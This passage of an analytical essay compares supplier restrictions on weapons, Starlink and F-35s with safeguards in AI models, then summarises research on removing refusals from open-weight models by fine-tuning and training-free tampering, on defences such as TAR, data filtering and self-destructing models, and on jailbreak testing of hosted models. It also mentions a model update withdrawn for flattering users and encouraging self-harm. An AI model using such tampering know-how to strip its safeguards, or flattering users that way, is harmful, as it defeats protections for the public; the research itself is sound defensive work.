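The United States then reversed its policy and sent Ukraine a version of ATACMS with a range of about 160 kilometres in October 2023. Biden approved the 300-kilometre version in February 2024, and Ukraine first fired it that April at a Russian airfield in Crimea, according to ABC News' *Ukraine uses long-range missiles secretly provided by US to hit Russian-held areas*. One official said Biden approved the longer-range version after Russia used North Korean ballistic missiles in Ukraine, which Washington had warned it not to do.

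The Americans may have restored the altered launchers, or Ukraine may have used others, such as the tracked launchers it had received from Britain, Germany and France. In either case, Ukraine did not have to defeat the limit. The remaining restriction was a political condition that Ukraine use the missiles only on its own territory, the kind of promise the officials had not trusted in 2022.

The alteration could have reassured Moscow, which had warned that supplying longer-range missiles would make the United States a party to the conflict. But Washington kept the change secret and refused to confirm it after the press reported it. It also delivered the long-range missiles so secretly that members of Congress were still demanding them after they had arrived. A Russian planner relying on public information would have learned of the limit about six months late, and would have learned that it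 had ended only when the missiles landed.

### Stolen harvesters in Chechnya

In spring 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, taking 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million, according to a CNN report in CTV News' *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. People in Ukraine used GPS to track some of the machines to a village in Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

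The whole account of the lock comes from one contact in Melitopol, whom CNN did not name. The contact also said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to bypass the protection, and could still make money by selling the machines for parts. Whether the consultants succeeded is unknown.

A remote lock of this kind works only if the machine can receive the command. A thief who disconnected the antenna before the command arrived might have kept a working harvester, if it could run without checking in. A device that is useless without its supplier's network doesn't have this weakness.

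### Starlink's borders

Ukrainian forces have relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since 2022 to share information and command troops, and since 2023 to control long-range drones, as Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) recounts. A hobbyist can build an unrestricted GPS receiver because GPS satellites broadcast to everyone, but Starlink satellites exchange data only with terminals that SpaceX accepts. Modifying a terminal therefore achieves little if the network rejects it. A company that hosts an AI model controls its users' access in much the same way.

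SpaceX's early limits on Starlink were geographic. The company does not offer the service in Russia, so Ukrainian drones lost their connection when they crossed the border, and Ukrainian units reportedly lost theirs during the 2024 incursion into Russia's Kursk region.

Accounts differ on what happened in Crimea. Meduza writes that Musk ordered Starlink to disable coverage there to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Musk said in 2023 that the coverage had never been on and that he had refused a request to activate it. In both accounts, the head of a private company decided whether a Ukrainian operation could use the network.

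Ukraine has since tried to get the border limit lifted. Its Defence Ministry asked for American approval and more than $1 billion in funding to use Starlink over Russia, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. The service was still unavailable there in October 2026.

### Shutting out Russian terminals

Russian troops in occupied Ukraine had Starlink too. Smugglers brought terminals in through third countries and registered them to front men (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). SpaceX could not fix this by changing where Starlink worked, because both armies were using it in the same places. DJI's 2022 offer of a no-fly zone over Ukraine had the same flaw. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukrainian drone operations.

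In autumn 2025, a Russian drone unit called Rubicon began fitting Starlink antennas to cheap fixed-wing drones, which let its pilots hunt moving vehicles 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines. On 29 January 2026, Fedorov, by then defence minister, said his team had contacted SpaceX, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use*.

Within days SpaceX imposed a speed limit as a stopgap. Jamestown Foundation puts the threshold at 75 kilometres an hour and DroneXL (2026) at roughly 75 to 90. Meduza reports that a terminal restarted itself after two minutes above 90. On those figures, a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour would cover 4 kilometres before losing its connection. A pilot could presumably cruise just under the limit and speed up for that final stretch, so the limit made long-range attacks slower and harder but did not rule them out.

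SpaceX also began disconnecting every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list approved by the Ukrainian Defence Ministry. This was the better solution, because it distinguished between users instead of places or speeds. Individuals could register one terminal online. Anyone with several had to take them to a government office, so that collaborators could not register terminals remotely for the Russian army.

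The block took effect in the first days of February. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's Defence Ministry, called it a "disaster" for the Russians and said their assaults had stopped in many areas. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but Russian commentators were nearly as gloomy. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* quotes a message in which Andrey Medvedev, a Moscow politician, complained of a "hellish mess".

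In *Don't believe in fairy tales* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander said that Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines. A partisan group's claim that Russian troops without communications had killed 12 of their own men remains unverified.

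The list also cut off some Ukrainian soldiers who had not yet registered. Many units used terminals that volunteers or the soldiers themselves had bought, and some feared that registration would lead to confiscation. The ministry updated the list only once a day, so soldiers who had registered might still have to wait.

Russian forces fell back on fibre-optic cable, chains of radio repeaters and relay drones, which all take more work than a satellite dish. According to one pro-war Russian channel, the army was looking for ways around the list and considering Chinese satellites, but both would take time. The Ukrainian deputy commander also expected the Russians to expand their alternatives eventually.

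### A speed cap on Ukraine's own drones

Ukraine's faster drones got a necessary exemption from the new speed limit through military accounts on Starshield, a secure version of Starlink that SpaceX developed for the US government. Ukraine's contract runs until April 2027 and Germany pays for it, according to a journalist's sources cited in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The arrangement kept Ukrainian drones flying while Russian ones lost their connections, but it made the Ukrainian drones' speed depend on a setting that the United States could change.

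On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starlink terminals began losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour. Beskrestnov said in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) that Ukraine had received no warning and that several missions had failed as a result. Some units lost their connections at 60 to 80 kilometres an hour, about the limit for ordinary terminals, which suggests that their exemption from that limit had stopped working altogether.

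| Date in 2026 | Limit on Starlink in Ukraine | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | Connection drops above about 75 to 90 km/h | Terminals without an exemption |
| Early February | Only approved terminals connect | Russian units and unregistered Ukrainians |
| 14 October | Connection drops above 160 km/h, and for some units above 60 to 80 km/h | Ukrainian forces with military accounts |
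| About 24 October | SpaceX's service returns to full speed | Ukrainian forces with military accounts |
| By 12 November | The 160 km/h cap returns | Ukrainian forces with military accounts |

Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official replied that "no such request was ever made by the president", which does not rule out a request by someone else in the White House. Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides on any limits. Zelensky told reporters that SpaceX later told Ukraine there were no restrictions and blamed a technical problem.

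The timing supports the officials' account. President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop its attacks on Russian oil refineries, blaming them for high fuel prices before the November midterm elections. Kirill Lyukov, who works on drones at a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi that the cap could not affect the refinery attacks because Starlink doesn't work over Russia. If the White House did impose the cap, it was presumably trying to pressure Kyiv by hurting other operations. Lyukov also thought a software fault was possible.

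A fault became a less likely explanation in November. Zoria (2026), in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, reported that the first cap had lasted ten days and that the same limit returned nearly three weeks after full speed was restored. The limit is about 100 miles an hour, a round number that suggests someone chose it. On 27 November a senior member of the Ukrainian military told Myronyshena (2026) that the cap applied only over occupied land (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). A random fault would rarely produce that pattern.

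The cap hurt Ukraine's attacks and probably its defence. A second military source told Myronyshena that some missions over occupied territory had suffered extremely high drone losses and that commanders had cancelled others. Zelensky said interceptor drones lost contact with their operators above 100 miles an hour and so could not catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 of these drones in November, twelve times as many as in August, according to Ukrainian figures in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). Zelensky's account is hard to reconcile fully with a cap that applies only over occupied land, unless the interceptors meet the attack drones there or the cap's area changed during the month.

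Ukrainian engineers started looking for a way around the cap. Iryna Terekh, technical director of the drone maker Fire Point, said the company had found one for attacks on Russian territory, according to Lenta.ru's *На Украине заявили об обходе ограничений Starlink для ударов по России* (2026), which cites an interview with Breaking Defense. The method is not public. Two weeks later, though, Myronyshena's source singled out Fire Point's own FP-2 among the drones badly affected, so the company had not yet solved the problem over occupied Ukraine.

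### Whether the F-35 has a kill switch

In early March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. European newspapers then revived an old rumour that the United States could use a hidden "kill switch" to remotely disable the F-35, the American stealth fighter that many NATO countries fly or have ordered.

Belgian, Swiss and US officials denied that the F-35 could be disabled remotely. General Frederik Vansina, the Belgian chief of defence, said on 5 March that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". Two days later, the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block its aircraft from outside and that Switzerland needed no consent to use them in its own defence. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said on 18 March, "There is no kill switch", according to an article of that title on Lockheed Martin's website.

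These governments and companies all had an interest in defending the aircraft, since they were buying or selling it. Vansina was also more cautious in his fuller statement, saying that Belgium had "no indication" that a remote shutdown was possible. A customer who can't inspect all the software can't prove that it contains no hidden command. Still, no evidence of one has emerged, and TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that the United States doesn't need one because it could stop supporting the aircraft.

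Before a flight, F-35 crews load mission data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and plot a route that avoids detection. Most foreign customers rely on a US Air Force unit to program and test these files, and American policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and got a final refusal in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman. An F-35 with old files can still fly, but it is easier to detect and shoot down.

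Maintenance also depends on the United States. An American computer network manages parts and repairs as well as mission planning. Many electronic components come in sealed boxes that customers have to send back to approved facilities for repair, because nobody in their own country is allowed to open them or knows how to fix them.

Spare parts are scarce even for customers in good standing. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the share of time F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. It attributed the fall partly to a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors.

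Withdrawing support would work much more slowly than a kill switch. To take invented figures, suppose a country has 40 working F-35s and loses 5 per cent of the remainder each month after the United States cuts off support. It would still have about 34 after three months and 22 after a year, so a cut-off might matter little in a short war but a great deal in a long one. Outdated mission data could become a problem sooner if the enemy moved its air defences or changed how its radars worked.

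In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, and blocked the delivery of aircraft Turkey had paid for. Israel is the only customer known to have negotiated terms that remove most of its dependence on the United States. It can operate its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance itself, but it still needs spare parts from abroad.

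Some analysts think the European debate focused on the wrong problem. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, acknowledged "real dependency" but said European air forces also rely on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions. Losing all of those would be more serious for a country than problems with its mission data files. Several allies, including Germany, want the F-35 partly to carry American nuclear bombs, which they already cannot use unless the US president releases them.

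The supplier country also depends on its allies. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, noted that the British company BAE Systems, a major supplier to American programmes, earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023. Disabling an ally's fighters would breach contracts and frighten other customers. In OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025), the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia said that even if the kill switch was a myth, the rumours probably showed a lack of trust.

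### Buyers look for a way out

A supplier that uses its control gives its customers a reason to leave, but how many can leave depends on what they would have to replace.

Fighter aircraft are among the hardest things to replace. Business AM's *F-35* (2026) reports that worries about sovereignty have led some countries to choose Sweden's Gripen over the F-35, though the Gripen has an American-designed engine. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a stealth fighter without the United States, and Turkey first flew its own, the Kaan, in 2024. But Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

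Such plans can fail. Germany had been developing a future combat aircraft with France and Spain, but the project collapsed in 2026. Despite distrust of the supplier, Germany still had no alternative to buy, and its options included ordering more F-35s, according to Sprenger (2026) in *After FCAS demise, Germany's options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*.

Satellite services may be easier to replace, because a customer can add a second network without scrapping the first. In September, before the cap on Ukraine's drones, Ruitenberg (2026), in *Europe's push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market*, described European governments rushing to acquire their own capabilities after American restrictions on satellite data in recent crises. By 1 December, Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, reported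 that the cap had led militaries to look for alternatives. A Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi that it had always expected this to happen and had some systems that did not need Starlink.

None of these alternatives will quickly match SpaceX's satellite network, which took years to launch. Even with the speed cap, Starshield connects drones that fly below 160 kilometres an hour, so Ukraine has kept using it. The United States can keep applying pressure for as long as Ukraine has nothing better.

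Russia has the strongest reason to build its own network, since it has no prospect of getting back on SpaceX's list. In February 2026 Meduza reported that production of satellites for Rassvet, the planned Russian equivalent of Starlink, had not started. *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026) reports that in October Ukraine named 49 Russian and Belarusian firms working on the network. Ukraine's allies had not sanctioned 23 of them. Rassvet is meant to serve the command vehicles of Russia's Iskander missiles, among other users.

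## Restrictions trained into AI models whose weights others hold

A Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites, and an F-35 needs a steady supply of American parts, but an open-weight AI model needs nothing from its maker once released. Anyone can download its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model), run the model on their own computers and change any of the weights.

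Companies that keep their weights on their own servers often screen requests and answers with separate programs. A maker can release these filters along with the weights, but whoever holds the weights can switch the filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). To stay with the model, a restriction has to be in the weights themselves.

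### How refusal training works

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word, choosing one, and repeating. Its maker first trains it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights a little at a time to make the actual next word more probable. The model picks up most of its knowledge at this stage.

Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. The maker pairs harmful requests with polite refusals and adjusts the weights until the refusals become the likely response. The chance that the model gives a correct harmful answer is

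P(correct answer) = P(no refusal) × P(correct, given no refusal).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 99 per cent of harmful requests before refusal training and that 70 per cent of its answers are correct. If the training cuts the share of requests it answers to 1 per cent, the share it answers correctly falls from about 69 per cent to 0.7 per cent. But its answers may still be correct 70 per cent of the time, so anyone who gets it to answer as often as before recovers nearly all the correct answers. In a 2023 study, Jain and colleagues called this kind of change a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

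A toy example shows how later training can hide something without removing it. It comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Their model is a single number that starts at zero. One harmful example pulls it a fraction η of the way towards a secret value, which is either +1 or −1. Each harmless example after that pulls it the same fraction of the way back to zero. After k harmless examples the number is

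±η(1 − η)ᵏ.

With η = 0.1 and 50 harmless examples, the model's output is now about ±0.0005, which looks like zero, but its sign still reveals the secret.

### What a coded lock has that a model lacks

A PAL depends on a secret code, but a model's refusals don't, so a limit on guesses would have nothing to protect.

A model's refusals come from the same weights as its useful answers, and the holder can read and alter all of them. The model therefore has no separate part to protect, as a bomb has in its decoder.

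The most important difference is that the holder can copy the weights. A thief who enters too many wrong codes can lose the use of the bomb, but someone with a model's weights can keep the original and experiment on copies, deleting any that fail, without the maker ever learning of the attempts.

Holders can also weaken the restriction by accident. Businesses often fine-tune a model, or train it further, on a small set of their own examples, such as customer enquiries. This can bring back harmful answers even if none of the examples is harmful.

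### Training against simulated tampering

By 2024 researchers had shown that a little fine-tuning could undo ordinary refusal training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR, a method intended to build a safeguard that survives thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. With TAR, the maker simulates fine-tuning attacks while training the model.

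The maker first applies an ordinary safeguard. In each of 750 rounds, the training program then simulates attacks of 64 steps, checks what they achieved, and adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks will achieve less. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

a × D(model after attack) + b × G(model before attack).

D is low if the model still lacks the dangerous knowledge after the attack, and G is low if the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The numbers a and b set how much each goal counts. Tamirisa and colleagues used a = 4 and b = 1.

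The definition of D mattered a great deal. When the researchers first tried to make the simulated attacker's errors as large as possible, the attacker struggled for a few steps and then quickly recovered. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about the dangerous text held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, using up to 28 different attacks. Most lasted 1,000 steps and some lasted 5,000. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25 per cent. Its questions cover expert subjects that are close to weapons work but not hazardous in themselves.

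| Subject | WMDP score, no safeguard | WMDP score, TAR after tampering (average) | General score, no safeguard | General score, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.3% | 67.3% | 54.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.6% | 68.2% | 57.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 68.2% | 55.8% |

The same attacks brought the biosecurity scores of models with the other safeguards in the comparison back to between 57 and 60 per cent, so TAR was a large improvement. But it also reduced the model's general ability by 12.4 points in the biosecurity test, or about 29 per cent of what the model had scored above guessing.

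Averaging over many attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because someone who holds the weights needs only one attack that works. If 26 attacks left the score at 28 per cent and two restored it to 70, the average would be only 31. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that two of their 28 attacks, both of the same type, defeated TAR.

The method protected refusals from tampering much less than it protected limits on the model's knowledge. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time on the TAR model and 72.5 per cent on the same model with ordinary refusal training.

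Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that the same attack on TAR could fail on one run and succeed on another. A bomb thief would find such odds discouraging, but they hardly matter to someone who can make copies. If an attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, to take an invented figure, the chance that at least one of 60 independent attempts succeeds is

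1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The 59 or so failures cost only computing time.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A maker does not have to hide dangerous knowledge that it never put into the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

For the strictest version, the researchers listed technical terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats, then dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8 to 9 per cent of the training documents, many of them harmless. In a less strict version, a small program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

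The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much tampering as the best safeguards added after training. Tests on unrelated subjects showed no loss of ability.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless encyclopaedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

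The likely reason is that refusing is one general behavior, while knowledge consists of many separate facts. A small change to the weights can switch off refusals on every subject, but restoring the facts about a virus requires someone to find or write text that contains them. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and think that truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

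The same reasoning would explain why other teams' models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic text, sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even incorrect biology made the models better at guessing the answers to multiple-choice questions.

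### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still learn from tampering, and the 305 million tokens used for this were about 1/1,800 of the text used to train the model. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues reported that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear in a new test on the same published models. The test was small, with three runs of 293 steps for each version. The filtered model still scored lower on questions outside its training set, at 54 per cent against 60, though scores varied between runs by almost that much. The result is a good reason to doubt the strongest claims for filtering, but it does not show that filtering has no effect.

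Rosati and colleagues explain mathematically why a model's ignorance of a subject can't by itself guarantee that it will learn the subject slowly. A biologist who has never read about a particular virus will still learn about it faster than a lawyer, and training on harmless biology could prepare a model in the same way. They also construct a simple model that contains no information about the forbidden answers and learns them in a single step.

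A user can also supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test.

This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who has the right document can read it without a model. But experts are better than novices at finding and combining documents, and a capable model might be too, even with gaps in its knowledge. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

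Filtering training data is hardest when the same ability has good and bad uses. A model that can find security flaws for a programmer to fix can also find them for an attacker. A developer could leave out all of virology and still sell a useful model, but a model trained without computer security would be bad at programming.

Filtering has also had mixed results outside the laboratory. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They couldn't say exactly why, because developers rarely publish how they filter or how much. The larger models that people want to use may also need stricter filtering if they can learn from fewer examples.

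### Models that lose ability when altered

Some researchers have tried to apply the idea behind the PAL's protective skin to AI by building models that become useless when someone fine-tunes them for harmful purposes.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe a method of this kind, SEAM. It relies on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a model's errors fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let h be the gradient for harmful examples and o the gradient for ordinary ones. If an attacker takes a small step of size η against h, the model's errors on ordinary tasks change by about

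−η(h · o),

where h · o is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposite directions. The change is then positive, so every step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. The method also moves the starting point further from harmful answers, so an attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

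Wang and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Their standard attack used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps. Without an attack, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent. Weak attacks left the model mostly harmless, and the strongest cut its general score to below 30 per cent, close to what guessing would score on some tests.

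The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised the harmfulness score above 10 per cent and left the general score above 30. No attack in their main test succeeded. In a separate test with kinds of harm not included in SEAM's training, a mild attack raised harmfulness to 11.7 per cent with general ability still near 50. SEAM narrowly failed by that standard, but did much better than the unprotected model, which scored 27.1 per cent.

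Self-destruction protects a model much less than it protects a bomb, because it ruins only the copy under attack and the holder still has the original. Its value therefore depends on whether every possible attack triggers it. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to preserve a model's abilities, leaving that to later research, and they lacked the resources to test very large models.

### Independent tests in 2026

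Most of these results come from the people who invented the defences. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report that a safeguard survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples, but that outside testers had confirmed several hundred steps at most.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five with built-in defences, and tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general ability.

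That condition matters because a model can comply with every request and still be useless. Without it, the version of one model that appeared most harmful scored only 18 per cent on the general test, down from 59 per cent.

Even with the condition, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defence scored 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so larger models did not seem to resist the attacks any better.

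TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, the clearest effect among the five built-in defences. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on the general test, against about 45 per cent for the same model without TAR. Most of this loss came from wrong answers and the rest from answers in the wrong format, so much of the apparent resistance to tampering may have been lost ability.

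Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. Four barely changed the average result on the two models that already had safety training. Two others cut the Llama models' general ability scores from between 38 and 46 per cent to between 7 and 9 per cent, and still didn't prevent harmful answers. The last, their own version of TAR, helped slightly on one model and not at all on the other two.

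The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used few harmful examples and little training. After the researchers tuned one defence for this attack, it cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a business that fine-tunes a model without checking its data carefully, even if it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion about TAR. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. Each test multiplied the share of dangerous questions the model got wrong by its score for general ability. The results were added up over the whole attack, so a model does well only if it stays both safe and useful.

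TAR came last because its general ability collapsed. A small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering came first. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per test, so small differences in the ranking mean little, but TAR's collapse was too large to be sampling error.

Neither comparison tested the *Deep Ignorance* models, so they provide little evidence about filtering. TamperBench tested refusals, which it distinguishes from safeguards that rely on a model's lack of knowledge.

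A holder doesn't always need to change the weights to get around these restrictions. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, reports tests of tampering that involves no training. The tampering substantially increased harmful answers from the three models tested. The makers of one model had built in safety from the start of training. Another had a self-destructive safeguard, which works by making retraining destructive and so can't protect against tampering that involves no retraining.

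Another approach, unlearning, is meant to delete knowledge from a finished model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning has tended to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, and very little further training can restore it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a newer variant, which is meant to stop a released model from learning a chosen ability later. If it worked, it would address the main weakness of filtering. But TAR also looked strong in its inventors' tests, so outsiders will need to attack the new method before anyone relies on it.

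### One altered copy serves everyone

For models too, the cost per user is F/N + m, where F is the one-off cost, N is the number of users it is spread over, and m is the cost of supplying each one.

Suppose someone spends $50,000 assembling text to restore a filtered model's missing knowledge. Renting two processors for 17 hours at $3 an hour each adds about $100. If 10,000 people use the result, F/N is about $5 per person. The $50,000 is an invented figure, but O'Brien and colleagues think collecting the text could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Removing trained refusals doesn't require collecting this text, so F is far lower. Casper and colleagues write that even thousands of steps of tampering may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

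For hardware, m is rarely zero. Russian volunteers needed hundreds of service centres to modify DJI drones one at a time, and each Xbox One has to be soldered separately. For a model, m is only the effort of a download, because the person who altered the model posts the result, and other users don't have to repeat the attack or even understand it.

Varying each unit slightly can protect hardware, but varying each customer's copy of a model would not protect its restrictions, because once someone had removed them from one copy, every customer could download that copy. The maker can force attackers to start again only by releasing a new model that people prefer to the old one.

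A high F still matters if it deters everyone who would publish the result, including the richest and most determined. A government that wants an altered model for its own use can pay the whole cost itself and tell nobody.

People are already sharing altered models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

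The maker of an AI model can't recall copies that others hold. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it hosts, after outsiders found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A drone maker can at least offer new firmware to owners who still want updates, but someone who has deliberately downloaded an altered model has no reason to accept a corrected one.

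Tying a model to particular hardware would make copies less useful, because the weights would run only on a chip that could prove it was approved. The maker would then have a separate part to protect, as in a games console. Casper and colleagues think this could help only in niche uses, because it needs specialised, secure chips. The model would also no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

### How far open-weight models trail

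A holder who can't alter one model may be able to download another. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed ones by only several months. Casper and colleagues put the gap at 6 to 12 months, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025.

If a leading hosted model refuses someone today, that person can probably get similar abilities from an open-weight model within a year and remove its refusals. Filtering could delay access to some kinds of knowledge for longer, but only if the makers of all the best open-weight models did it, because people could otherwise use a capable model that wasn't filtered.

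Makers have also published little evidence that they test how well their models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose maker had reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

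## Restrictions on a model that the restricted party controls

Most people who use the leading AI models send requests to the company's servers and never hold the weights. The company can record every request, fix a weakness for all users at once and close the account of anyone who misuses the model, much as SpaceX can cut off a Starlink terminal. Someone who wants a forbidden answer has to try for it on the company's servers, with no private copy to practise on.

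Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has limits of this kind. When a user asks about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's servers pass the question to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests, so a user gains little by tricking it into helping. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards activate in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the company also keeps all traffic for 30 days so it can look for attacks it missed.

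Testers often measure such safeguards by how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one. Anthropic said that testing of Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak, but a failed search is weak evidence unless the testers were skilled and had plenty of time.

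Seven hours of work would not deter a serious attacker. But a method that works on a hosted model may not work for long, because the company can notice it and block it. Everyone who was using it then has to find another and spend the effort F again.

### One model, several sets of limits

These safeguards restrain Anthropic's customers. Anthropic itself can change them, and it has released the same underlying model with different limits for different people.

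| Version, June 2026 | Intended users | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public | Safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| Fable 5, adjusted | Approved biology researchers | Cybersecurity safeguards only |
| Mythos 5 | Selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Safeguards lifted in some areas, including cybersecurity |

The adjusted version for biologists, which i-SCOOP described as a planned programme, shows that Anthropic can switch off one group of safeguards and leave another on. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) again describes two versions of one underlying model. General customers get the version with strong safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the other.

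Governments also get special versions of models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, and advertised that the models refused less often when working with classified material. Forrester lists the US government among the users of Mythos 5.

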